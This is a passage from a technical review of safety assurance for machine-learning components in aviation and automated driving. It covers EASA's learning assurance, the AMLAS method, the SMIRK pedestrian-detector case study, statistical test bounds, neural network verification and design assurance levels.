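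The data must be both complete and representative. They are complete if they cover every relevant combination of conditions, and representative if those conditions appear in the same proportions as in operation. If fog occurs on 1% of flights, a representative set of 10,000 images has about 100 with fog, which may be too few to show fog at every altitude, distance and time of day. Adding more fog images makes the set more complete but less representative, so testers have to correct for the extra fog when they calculate an overall error rate.

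To check completeness, engineers can divide each condition into ranges and count the images in every combination of ranges. Ten conditions with five ranges each give nearly ten million combinations. To check representativeness, engineers can use standard statistical tests to compare simple quantities, such as altitude or brightness, with their expected distributions. Image content is much harder to check, and EASA notes that nobody can codify every possible background.

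Developers divide the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set. In safety-related applications, the test set must share no items with the other two. If a test reveals a weakness and developers change the data or the training in response, they may need a new test set. Otherwise, repeated rounds of testing and fixing would gradually fit the model to the test.

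EASA expects developers to show that they can reproduce the training and that small disturbances, such as a few labelling errors, don't change the result much. It doesn't accept components that continue to learn in service. It also wants a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. A standard bound from statistical learning theory is

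√[(*d* × ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*]

where *n* is the number of training examples, *δ* is the chance that the bound fails, and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible that type of model is. With *d* = 1,000, 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is 23 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 124 million examples, and large networks usually have much higher values of *d*. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks and suggests using a large test set to obtain a bound that doesn't depend on the model's complexity.

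When verifying the network on the test set, engineers have to measure its average performance and also test how it handles sensor noise, rare combinations of conditions, bad weather, inputs from outside the design domain and inputs chosen to mislead it.

Finally, engineers move the trained model to its target hardware. They remove the parts used only in training, convert the rest to another format and may change the arithmetic to make it run faster. These changes can alter the model's output. If the network gives a pedestrian a score of 0.501 and the detection threshold is 0.500, a rounding difference of 0.002 can cause the system to miss the pedestrian. EASA therefore wants engineers to state in advance which properties the move must preserve and how much deviation is acceptable. To check this, they can repeat the same tests on the converted model or use mathematical proof, which the next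 section covers. If an optimisation does change the model's behaviour, they have to return to the learning steps. Graphics processors need new guidance because the timing of their operations can vary in ways that existing hardware guidance doesn't cover.

### How York's AMLAS method compares

The University of York developed *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) for use in any industry. It describes six stages that run in parallel with development. As in the W-shaped process, engineers who find a problem late may have to return to the data or even the requirements.

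| AMLAS stage | Closest part of EASA's process |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the component's role in the system's safety | System safety assessment and allocation of requirements |
| 2. Set safety requirements for the component | Component requirements and operational design domain |
| 3. Manage the data | Data management |
| 4. Train the model | Learning management and training |
| 5. Verify the model | Verification of the trained model |
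| 6. Deploy the model in the system | Implementation on target hardware, then integration |

EASA lists objectives that a company should meet, and gives more attention than AMLAS to the second build, on the target hardware. AMLAS puts more weight on the argument. Each of its stages ends with an explicit case that the evidence supports a claim about the component, and Borg and colleagues count 34 pieces of evidence across the whole process.

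Both methods leave much of the detail to the developers. Werner and colleagues point out that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or methods for meeting them. The methods need further changes for components that learn by trial and error, because these don't learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the AMLAS stages for such components, using the example of a vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and spending little time in unsafe zones.

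### A pedestrian detector with a published safety case

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK without involving the inventors of AMLAS, and published the argument, data and code. They chose very easy conditions: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, then rejects images that don't resemble the training data, so that the car won't brake for objects such as traffic cones.

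The simulator has eight human figures. The developers trained the pedestrian detector on three of them, all adults in ordinary clothes, and kept three others for final verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers from a different company ran this verification on 208,884 images.

| Measure | Limit used in the test | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
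|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The pedestrian detector alone produced too many false detections. Adding the anomaly detector fixed that, but the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 165 to about 2,900. The component still passed all four tests, and Borg and colleagues concluded that it met its requirements.

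The results for each figure are less reassuring. The anomaly detector raised the number of images in which the component missed the construction worker from 54 to 2,600, out of about 67,600. For the woman, the number rose only from 74 to 87. The construction worker probably looked unfamiliar to a network that had learned from people in ordinary clothes. A method that rejects unfamiliar objects can also reject unfamiliar people, and road workers spend more time near traffic than most people. SMIRK never reconsiders a rejected object, so one wrong rejection can stop the car from braking for that person later.

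The published test is also looser than the written requirement. The requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, the component misses a pedestrian in no more than one image. This allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, but the test allowed them in 3%. The complete component had them in 2.3%, so it passes the test but fails the requirement.

Average detection rates are also only loosely related to danger. A detection counts as false if the network's box overlaps too little with the true outline, even though braking would be the right response. But the component missed about 22% of pedestrians who were only partly in the picture. They appeared in only 1,031 of the verification images, so these misses barely affected the average, even though a person entering the camera's view may be about to step into the road.

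Tests of the whole system come closer to measuring harm. In 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity every time and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two, a pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and braking barely slowed the car before impact. SMIRK never braked for a geometric shape in the 13 scenarios that tested this.

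The biggest gap comes from the simulator. Only scripted objects appear on its roads, so the component has been exposed to hardly any objects other than pedestrians. Every pedestrian also has the same radar signature. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't analysed how well the safety case would transfer to a real vehicle. SMIRK shows that engineers can complete a safety case of this kind, but it provides little evidence about real roads.

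### How much a test set can support

Suppose that testers draw *n* images independently from the conditions a network will meet in service. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true error rate is more than *ε* above the measured one is at most *e*^(−2*nε*²). Setting this chance to 5% gives

*ε* = √(ln 20 / 2*n*)

If the network makes no errors at all, the rule of three gives a tighter limit.

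| Independent images | Margin to add to the measured error rate | Limit after a test without errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 percentage points | 3 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.39 points | 3 in 100,000 |
| 10 million | 0.039 points | 3 in 10 million |

With 100,000 images, a measured error rate of 1% supports a claim that the true rate is at most about 1.4%. These limits hold for a network of any size, and the testers don't need to know how it works. But making Hoeffding's margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many images.

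The limits also apply to single images, while safety targets usually apply to hours of operation. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of 3 in 100,000 allows about one wrong image every hour. One wrong image may be harmless if the next one is right, but ten wrong images in a row may cause harm.

SMIRK's errors tend to come in a row. With the anomaly detector on, the component missed about 2% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more, but the actual share was six times as high. For the pedestrian detector alone, the share was about 70 times as high as it would be if its misses were independent.

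Clustering also reduces the amount of evidence the test provides. SMIRK's 208,884 verification images come from only 1,888 scripted scenarios, and neighbouring images in a scenario are almost identical. Counting scenarios as the independent units raises Hoeffding's margin from 0.27 to 2.8 percentage points. Even that margin is too narrow for SMIRK's performance on pedestrians in general, because all the pedestrian scenarios use the same three figures. Borg and colleagues also chose the scenarios to cover a grid of speeds, angles and distances, so the results aren't a random sample of any real traffic.

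Testers can deal with clustering by counting whole encounters or hours instead of images, which supports more modest but still useful claims. In the earlier drone example, 3,000 representative flight hours without a dangerous command would justify the partial credit that makes the guard's target a thousand times less strict, provided the remaining dangerous commands are no harder to stop.

### Weighting errors by how often conditions occur

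A single error rate can be misleading if the test conditions don't match those in service. Dong and colleagues address this in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often the network errs within each cell, and weight that figure by how often such inputs occur in operation:

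failure rate = Σ (frequency of cell) × (error rate in cell)

Suppose that a network errs on one image in 100,000 in clear weather and one in 100 in fog. If 1% of driving is in fog, the overall rate is about 1.1 errors per 10,000 images. If 5% is in fog, the rate for the same network is about 5.1. Engineers therefore have to estimate how often each condition occurs as well as the error rate in it. They can test only a tiny fraction of the cells for camera images, so the result also depends on assumptions about the untested cells.

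A coarser division is easier to fill with data. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divided driving by weather and time of day and measured how often a network detected people in real road images. The network found 65.3% of people overall and about 65% on clear days, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

For each situation, the estimate starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which represent having no information. The estimate for fog at dawn or dusk is therefore (5 + 1) / (22 + 2), or 25%. The method also gives a plausible range for the true rate, about 10% to 44%, which is wide because there is so little evidence. When there was only one truck on a foggy night and the network missed it, the estimate was one in three instead of zero, with very high uncertainty.

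Engineers can use the estimate and its uncertainty to decide what to do next. If the estimate shows poor performance with high certainty, they should improve the network or keep it out of those conditions. If the estimate is uncertain, they should collect more data. Herd and colleagues assume that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation, but failures may cluster in cases nobody has separated out, such as people in dark clothes at night. They also count a missed pedestrian in front of the car the same as one far away. Adding more conditions would help with the clustering, but it would also multiply the number of situations and leave many with almost no data.

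In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a way to certify a neural network from statistical test results. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the network must withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens. Testers then apply many random disturbances to each sample image. They fit a normal distribution to the network's confidence in the strongest wrong answer and use it to calculate how often the network would choose that answer. They then use Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin of error, because they have tested only a sample of images.

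The calculation worked well on small networks. On a 300-neuron network for aircraft collision avoidance, it came within 1% of the exact counts and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. It is also sensible to separate measuring risk from deciding how much is acceptable, because engineering methods can't determine how much risk the public should accept.

Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an emergency brake and a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, but the method can't realistically support that target. With Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. At a million samples a second, the test would last more than 70,000 years. Fitting a normal distribution doesn't solve this, because a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the average, where testers have almost no data to check whether the curve still fits. The method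 also starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so it measures how easily glare makes the network lose a pedestrian it has detected but leaves out pedestrians the network missed from the start. Levy and Perl report no measured failure rate for the emergency brake.

### Whether the data represent service

All these calculations depend on the data resembling the inputs the component will meet. Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis studied this and related problems in MLEAP, a two-year research project supported by EASA. *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's announcement of the final report, lists three topics: whether data are representative, what guarantees developers can give for new inputs, and how robust models and their training are.

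MLEAP found no general test for completeness. According to EASA's concept paper, the project concluded that engineers must assess each case separately with several methods, and that this mostly takes extensive expert work and judgement. A major difficulty is that engineers rarely have reliable information about how often different events occur in the conditions where the component will operate.

The project did identify methods that help. Engineers can compress the data into two or three dimensions and look for empty regions or dense clusters. They can measure how complex different parts of the data are, since a complex region may need more examples than it has. They can also check whether the training and test sets resemble each other. But a two-dimensional plot can hide gaps in the other dimensions, and two sets from the same source can resemble each other while both lack the same kinds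 of examples. SMIRK's training and test images, for example, all came from one simulator.

### Whether a good process makes a good component

Much of learning assurance concerns how developers work, and a careful process doesn't guarantee a safe result. Conventional aviation software has a safety record that supporters can cite, but its reviewers could compare each part of a program with written requirements. Reviewers of a neural network can examine the data, the training and the test results, but usually can't trace each requirement to a part of the network that fulfils it. Components developed under learning assurance don't yet have a comparable service record. SCSC acknowledges that its objectives have a much stronger basis in theory than in practice.

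SMIRK supports both sides of this argument. The developers followed a demanding process with independent verification, and the system still had a serious weakness with construction workers. But the process required them to break down the results by type of pedestrian, and the average alone would have hidden the weakness. A good process makes problems easier to find, but somebody still has to look at the evidence and decide that they matter.

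Supporters also reply that assurance continues after deployment. EASA wants systems to record data in service so that engineers can track performance, detect when conditions have changed and investigate incidents. Before giving a new component any control, a company can run it in shadow mode, where it processes real sensor data but its outputs have no effect. Herd and colleagues suggest using each success or failure to update the estimate for the situation in which it occurred. Engineers can also collect this kind of evidence from a component operating behind a guard.

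Shadow mode can supply far more realistic data than a simulator, but finding the network's errors requires knowing the right answers. If the network misses a pedestrian, the error goes unnoticed unless another sensor, a human reviewer or a near miss reveals it. If the checker makes the same mistake as the network, the error stays undetected, as it did with two perception systems.

Performance can also change over time, and a long record of good performance then hides the change. Suppose a component fails in 1% of its first 10,000 recorded encounters, and then a worn camera raises the rate to 5%. After another 1,000 encounters, the combined failure rate is still only about 1.4%. Herd and colleagues' method has this problem because it gives old and new observations equal weight. Giving more weight to recent ones would reveal the change sooner but would leave engineers with less evidence for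 each estimate.

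## Mathematical proof about trained networks

Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, a proof can cover every input in a set, and it needs no random sample or long service record. That makes it the most direct answer to the claim that nobody understands learned components well enough to rely on them. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) takes the hopeful view that formal verification gives strong assurance that the analysed system behaves safely even in the worst case. The value of this assurance depends on which inputs and which property the proof covers.

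### How a verifier works

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs must have. It either proves that the property holds for every input in the set or finds a counterexample, an input for which the property fails. It can also run out of time before doing either.

A made-up network has two inputs, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons. The first neuron computes *x* + *y* and the second computes *x* − *y*. Each outputs its result, or zero if the result is negative, a common design called a ReLU. The network's output is the first neuron's output minus the second's. The engineers want to prove that the network's output never falls below −0.5.

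The simplest method finds the lowest and highest value of each neuron. The first neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output is at least 0 − 1 = −1. This bound is too weak to prove the property, but it isn't a counterexample either, because the two extremes can't occur together. The first neuron is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and the second is 1 only when *x* is 1.

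Splitting the inputs at 0.5 solves this. If *x* is at most 0.5, the second neuron is at most 0.5, so the output is at least 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. If *x* is at least 0.5, the first neuron is at least 0.5, so the output is at least 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. These two cases cover every input, which completes the proof.

A verifier can also keep its bounds as formulas. The second neuron never exceeds (*x* − *y* + 1)/2, so the output is at least

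*x* + *y* − (*x* − *y* + 1)/2 = 0.5*x* + 1.5*y* − 0.5

and this is never below −0.5. The best current verifiers combine such formulas with splitting. Had the engineers asked for an output of at most 1.5, a verifier would have found the counterexample *x* = *y* = 1, where the output is 2.

Splitting can take a great deal of computation. Each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. A good verifier rules out huge numbers of these at once, but it isn't guaranteed to do so for a particular network.

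### From ACAS Xu to much larger networks

Neural network verification had its first well-known success with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance, but the resulting table was too large for flight computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers that describe the encounter, and scores five possible advisories.

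In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a verifier for ReLU networks, and used it to check ten properties of these networks. One property requires that, at certain distances and speeds, a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some checks took seconds, others days, and a few never finished.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of an annual contest that still includes these checks, now with a limit of 116 seconds each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the main track's 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A proof would cover far more in some of these problems than in others.

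| Network | Parameters | Inputs in one problem | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight variables | The advice suits the encounter |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | The whole range of two to six state variables | States marked safe stay safe |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One image, with each colour value changed by at most 1 on a scale of 255 | The classification stays the same |
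| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | One image, with changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image | The classification stays the same |

VGGNet-16 is about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, but each of its verification problems covers a much smaller part of the network's task. A VGGNet-16 property applies to slightly altered copies of one photograph, whereas an ACAS Xu property can apply to a whole class of aircraft encounters.

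The 94% is also a score on problems designed for verifiers. The team that proposed the contest's vision transformers reduced the number of layers and attention heads, and the resulting networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The contest's object detector works on images of 52 by 52 pixels.

Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this reduces its accuracy. One contest benchmark uses networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. A network trained to withstand changes of 2 steps in 255 classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the correct answer stable for 66.0%. For a similar network trained to withstand 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A detector wrong that often would be no use in a car, even if its answers were stable.

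### Trusting the verifier

Verifiers themselves have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none among its 3,108 solved problems, although its developers used Claude to write the code over two months. By the rule of three, this record suggests that its error rate is below about one in 1,000 on similar problems.

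Even that figure assumes that the contest catches every error. When tools give conflicting results, the organisers accept a counterexample only if running the network confirms it. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed if no other tool finds an input that refutes it. Some benchmarks address this by including problems with known but hidden counterexamples. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that other software can check. Engineers could then use a small, well-understood checker to check the proofs from a large, untrusted prover, applying the dependability route to their own tools.

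Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds at every step, so a borderline output can violate a property that was proved. For an aircraft, the proof has to account for the arithmetic of the converted network on its final hardware, or leave a margin larger than the rounding error.

### Safety Nets

Ten properties leave most of a network's behaviour unspecified. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center set a much stricter requirement for collision avoidance. The system must give the same advice as the original table at every point in the table. They tested the idea on two simplified open-source systems, HCAS, which advises pilots to turn left or right, and VCAS, which advises them to climb or descend.

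A Safety Net combines small networks with a correction table. Engineers build and use it in four steps:

1. They train the networks on every grid point in the original table, using 40 networks for HCAS and nine for VCAS.
2. They run the networks at every grid point and compare the advice with the table's.
3. They store each point where a network is wrong, together with the right advice, in the correction table.
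4. In flight, the system rounds the situation to the nearest grid point and looks there first. It uses the network only if the correction table has no entry for that point.

Learning assurance normally forbids testing a network on its training data. It is legitimate here because the networks never have to handle a grid point they weren't trained on. The method doesn't need a verifier, since the list of points is finite. At the reported speed of about 46 microseconds per answer, a desktop processor could check all 36.5 million VCAS points in half an hour.

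| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks' average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Reduction from 4 GiB | About 860 times | About 18 times |

With the corrections, agreement at the grid points is 100%. Even a badly trained network would reach 100%, but it would need a larger correction table. For inputs that are grid points, Christensen and colleagues can offer EASA a generalisation gap of exactly zero instead of a statistical bound.

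The study makes a better case for the checking than for the compression, because the size reductions are measured against a much larger system. The 4 GiB is what the full ACAS X system would need, while HCAS and VCAS use much smaller grids. HCAS, for example, fixes the speed of both aircraft. Storing one byte of advice for every grid point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets take. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB. They also warn that a production system would be considerably larger, since one part of a full horizontal system could have over a billion points.

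### Between the grid points, and behind the table

Real aircraft are almost never exactly on a grid point. HCAS has a grid point for every 9 degrees of bearing, so rounding can change the other aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees, which is nearly 1,600 feet sideways at a distance of 20,000 feet. The original systems blend the scores of neighbouring points, so their advice between points can differ from the Safety Net's, even though the two agree at every grid point.

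A 2021 version of the method avoided this gap. Its developers divided the situations into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers, including Reluplex, to check the network's possible advice throughout each box. Any box without a proof went into the correction table. These checks covered the space between grid points, but only for one fixed pair of speeds and a time of zero seconds to the closest approach. The 2026 study covers many more moments in an encounter but tests only individual points. Nobody has yet combined that wider range with continuous coverage for a full-size system.

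Agreement with the table also doesn't show that the table is safe. The table comes from a mathematical model of how aircraft move and what each advisory is likely to achieve. If the model assumes that pilots respond within five seconds and they take ten, a perfect copy of the table gives the same bad advice. Safety also depends on the whole sequence of advisories, because each one changes the situation in which the system chooses the next. Researchers have proved some properties of such sequences for HCAS and VCAS, but that is a separate task from showing that a network matches the table.

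Safety Nets don't fit fully into either route. The correction table sits outside the network and overrides it, as a guard does, but it corrects only the errors that engineers found before the flight. At about 98% of the VCAS grid points, the network's answer is used unchanged, and the safety argument relies on it fully. Retraining the network would make the table obsolete, whereas the guards in Wan and colleagues' theorem keep working with any component. The design is closest to input partitioning, where a conventional part handles the inputs on which the network is weak.

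On balance, this is an unusually strong form of the trustworthiness route. The engineers don't need to know how the network arrives at its advice, because they have compared every answer it can give with a specification that people can examine. For a small, finite task with a complete specification, this exhaustive check is enough to show that the network meets the specification. The specification may still fail to match the real world, as it may for conventional software.

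### Why perception is different

A colour image 52 pixels square contains 8,112 numbers, each from 0 to 255. The number of possible images has more than 19,000 digits, so they cannot be checked one by one. Verifiers can check huge sets of images at once, but someone has to define each set and the right answer for it.

The property usually chosen for proof is robustness, which means that small changes to an image don't change the network's answer. This is useful because changes too small for people to see can fool image classifiers. But a network that never reports a pedestrian is perfectly robust. If a detector misses someone in a dark coat, a verifier may well prove that it also misses them in every slightly altered copy of the image. If that person takes one more step, many pixels change by far more than these proofs allow. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same objection, arguing that a car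 needs accurate perception. They add that the techniques for guaranteeing robustness have not scaled to a self-driving car's object detector.

A proof of accurate perception would need a statement such as "for every image that contains a pedestrian, the network marks the pedestrian's position". But the set of images that contain a pedestrian has no formal definition. A precise rule defining that set would itself be a pedestrian detector and could replace the network.

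One way round this is to describe the scene instead of the pixels. In another contest benchmark, a second network generates images of a vehicle at a given distance, and the verifier checks that the distance estimated from the image stays close to the given one. Engineers can specify this property because it is expressed in metres. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a vehicle half hidden by spray, the proof doesn't cover that case, and engineers still have to ask whether their data represent the road.

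Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that proofs about neural networks are often closer to static analysis than to full verification. Static analysis examines a program without running it, for example to show that it never divides by zero. A program can pass this check and still calculate the wrong braking distance. The comparison is fair for robustness and for the ten ACAS Xu properties, which rule out particular kinds of bad behaviour. It is too harsh for Safety Nets, which match a complete specification at every grid point. Static analysis also earns some assurance credit in conventional safety cases, so proofs comparable to it still have some value.

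Proof comes closest to system safety when the inputs are physical quantities. The safety certificates in the contest are networks that mark which states of a machine are safe. The verifier has to prove, over the whole range of states, that every marked state is within the limits and that the controller's next action always leads to another marked state. These are essentially the conditions for the recoverable set that a guard relies on. A proven network could therefore help engineers build a guard for a machine whose recoverable set is too complicated to calculate by hand. The proof would still depend on the equations for how the machine moves and on sensors that measure its state correctly.

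### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for using proof is "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. It has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification within the world model.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposal speculative, in line with their general doubts about fault avoidance for AI. They also regard assuring perception and world models as the fundamental problem in dependable AI, and a proof that starts from a world model assumes that problem is solved.

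Supporters of the proposal have two good replies. First, the world model can include uncertainty, so the verifier can prove an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of giving an absolute guarantee. Second, the verifier can check each action the AI proposes, and block the action if it can't find a proof, without analysing a huge network from the inside.

The second reply makes the verifier a guard, which moves the proposal towards the dependability route. This is plausible for the geofenced drone, but in a city car the verifier, like any other guard, would depend on learned perception.

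The first reply helps only as far as engineers can justify the world model. Suppose they prove that, if the model is right, the probability of harm on a journey is below one in a billion, but they are only 99% confident that the model is right. If they must assume that harm is certain when the model is wrong, they can claim only that the probability of harm is below about one in 100. AI systems that write machine-checked proofs could make such a proof much easier to produce, but they would not increase engineers' confidence in the model.

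## How aviation certification gives credit for each route

Regulators decide how much credit an aircraft maker gets for a mathematical proof, a good test record or a well-designed guard. They do this mostly through the design assurance level, a grade from A to E for how rigorously engineers develop a part. For a learned component, the main question is whether it can have a lower level when an assured guard contains the hazard. If it can't, the maker has to assure the component almost as though the guard didn't exist.

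### From a hazard to a level

Engineers first ask what could happen if an aircraft function stopped working or gave a wrong result, and the worst plausible outcome sets the level. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024 by the FAA, the American regulator, matches five classes of hazard to the five levels. The rates below are the customary targets for large airliners. The last column counts the objectives that DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets at each level.

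| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Tolerable rate | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | A | Once in a billion flight hours | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | B | Once in 10 million | 69 |
| Major: much smaller safety margins | C | Once in 100,000 | 62 |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | D | Once in 1,000 | 26 |
| No safety effect | E | No target | 0 |

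A level can't be read as a failure rate, because meeting the 71 objectives of level A shows only that a program's developers looked very hard for mistakes, not that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Going from level A to level C removes only nine objectives, but it cuts the number that need an independent check from 30 to 5. The largest drop in the number of objectives is between levels C and D.

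Some of this checking is not meaningful for a neural network. At level C and above, testers must measure how much of the program's code their tests exercise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. Full coverage is therefore almost no evidence of how the network will behave on other inputs.

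The same failure can also lead to different levels on different aircraft. The FAA expects the most safety from scheduled passenger flights and accepts more risk from small drones. It suggests that level D may be enough for a small drone's system, even if that system's failure could cause loss of control. The network that flies the geofenced drone might therefore start at level D, before anyone claims credit for the guard.

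### How independent parts share a level

If one part can cause a catastrophe by itself, that part needs level A. If a catastrophe requires two independent parts to go wrong, engineers can divide the assurance requirements between them. The usual rules come from ARP4754, the guidelines for developing aircraft systems.

| Worst failure of the function | One part alone | Two independent parts |
|---|---|---|
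| Catastrophic | A | A and at least C, or B and B |
| Hazardous | B | B and at least D, or C and C |
| Major | C | C and any level, or D and D |

The lower assurance level given to a component must still be high enough for any harm that component can cause alone. If a neural network can injure passengers with violent manoeuvres that its guard doesn't prevent, the guard doesn't reduce the assurance level the network needs for that harm.

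The parts should be independent in two ways. They should work differently, so that one mistaken requirement doesn't make both fail, and they should be developed separately enough that one programming mistake doesn't end up in both. A guard that checks a landing against the network's own picture of the runway would be unlikely to meet the first condition.

For a conventional system, these rules give partial credit for a guard. A level A guard allows the complex function behind it to drop to level C, a reduction that Fenn and colleagues doubted anyone could justify for a neural network. Even if regulators granted it, the drop would reduce the work least for the most severe hazards. Conventional software behind a guard for a catastrophic hazard still has to meet 62 of the 71 objectives, whereas the dependability route in its pure form would require none of them.

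### EASA's ceiling for learned parts

EASA calls its approach an AI trustworthiness framework and divides it into four building blocks. One is an analysis of the application's safety, security and ethics, which every applicant must complete. The other three are AI assurance (which includes learning assurance), human factors, and safety risk mitigation. How thoroughly an applicant must address these three depends on the assurance level and the AI's authority.

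EASA grades an AI system's authority on a separate scale. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI can act while a person keeps full oversight, and Level 3 AI has full authority to decide and act. The two scales are largely independent, so a Level 1 system that only gives advice can still be safety-critical if bad advice could bring down the aircraft.

Under the 2024 concept paper, EASA will at first accept only applications whose learned constituents contain nothing at level A or B. A constituent is the package that holds one or more trained models and the ordinary software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. For unsupervised learning, in which the training examples have no labels, the highest level EASA will accept is D. EASA explains that it has little operating experience to draw on and that methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels don't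 exist yet.

The number of test hours required puts a practical boundary in about the same place. By the rule of three, supporting the customary target takes 3,000 failure-free hours at level D and 300,000 at level C. A hundred airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year with the network in shadow mode could collect 300,000 hours in one year, if someone can tell when the network is wrong. The same fleet would take 100 years to collect enough hours for level B and 10,000 years for level A.

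### Whether a guard can lower the network's level

The concept paper also rules out any reduction of assurance level for items within a learned constituent. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that a network must meet the full rigour of its assigned level even when it is one part of a larger system. This leaves open whether an independent guard outside the constituent may influence which level engineers assign in the first place.

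Suppose a network's wrong output could destroy the aircraft, but only if a separate conventional guard also fails. On a permissive reading of the restriction, engineers can assign level A to the guard and level C to the whole learned package, but can't assign lower levels to parts of that package. On a strict reading, the guard can't justify a lower level for the network, so the network stays at level A and EASA won't accept it.

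Even under the permissive reading, C is the only level the network can have for a catastrophic hazard, because it is the lowest the conventional rules allow and the highest EASA allows. The conventional rules also allow two level B parts, but the network would be one of them and so would exceed EASA's ceiling.

For now, EASA can settle such questions project by project through special conditions and documents called certification review items. The concept paper isn't binding, and EASA says it will revisit both restrictions as experience grows.

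### What EASA accepts when nobody can fully explain a model

The safety risk mitigation block is based on the expectation that engineers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough. An applicant may then address the remaining risk by monitoring the network's output in real time, shutting the AI-based system down safely when necessary, and recovering through a traditional backup. Where it makes sense, the crew can also have a switch to turn off a function whose errors distract them.

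This is effectively runtime assurance, but EASA uses it for a different purpose. Under the dependability route, engineers design the guard first and then work out how little they need to know about the network, whereas under EASA's guidance they first plan the activities in the other three blocks and then decide whether gaps in learning assurance and explainability call for extra protection. The guard makes up for missing evidence about the network, but the concept paper doesn't say that the guard also lowers the assurance level required of the network.

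Suppose a level C network finds the runway in camera images, but its developers can't produce a useful bound on its performance on new images. They could add a monitor that compares the network's position estimate with satellite navigation and switches to a conventional landing aid when the two disagree. EASA might accept the monitor as compensation for the weak bound, but it wouldn't for a weak safety assessment or poor cybersecurity, because it allows this kind of mitigation only for gaps in learning assurance and explainability.

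EASA does not specify how much evidence a guard can replace. It asks that the mitigation match the remaining risk, and considers mitigation more likely to be necessary when the component is more critical, has more authority or has less service experience. An applicant with an excellent guard could therefore argue that it makes up for a large gap in the evidence, and an EASA specialist could reasonably disagree. This flexibility is useful while everyone is learning, but it makes it hard for a company deciding what to build to predict how much credit a guard will earn.

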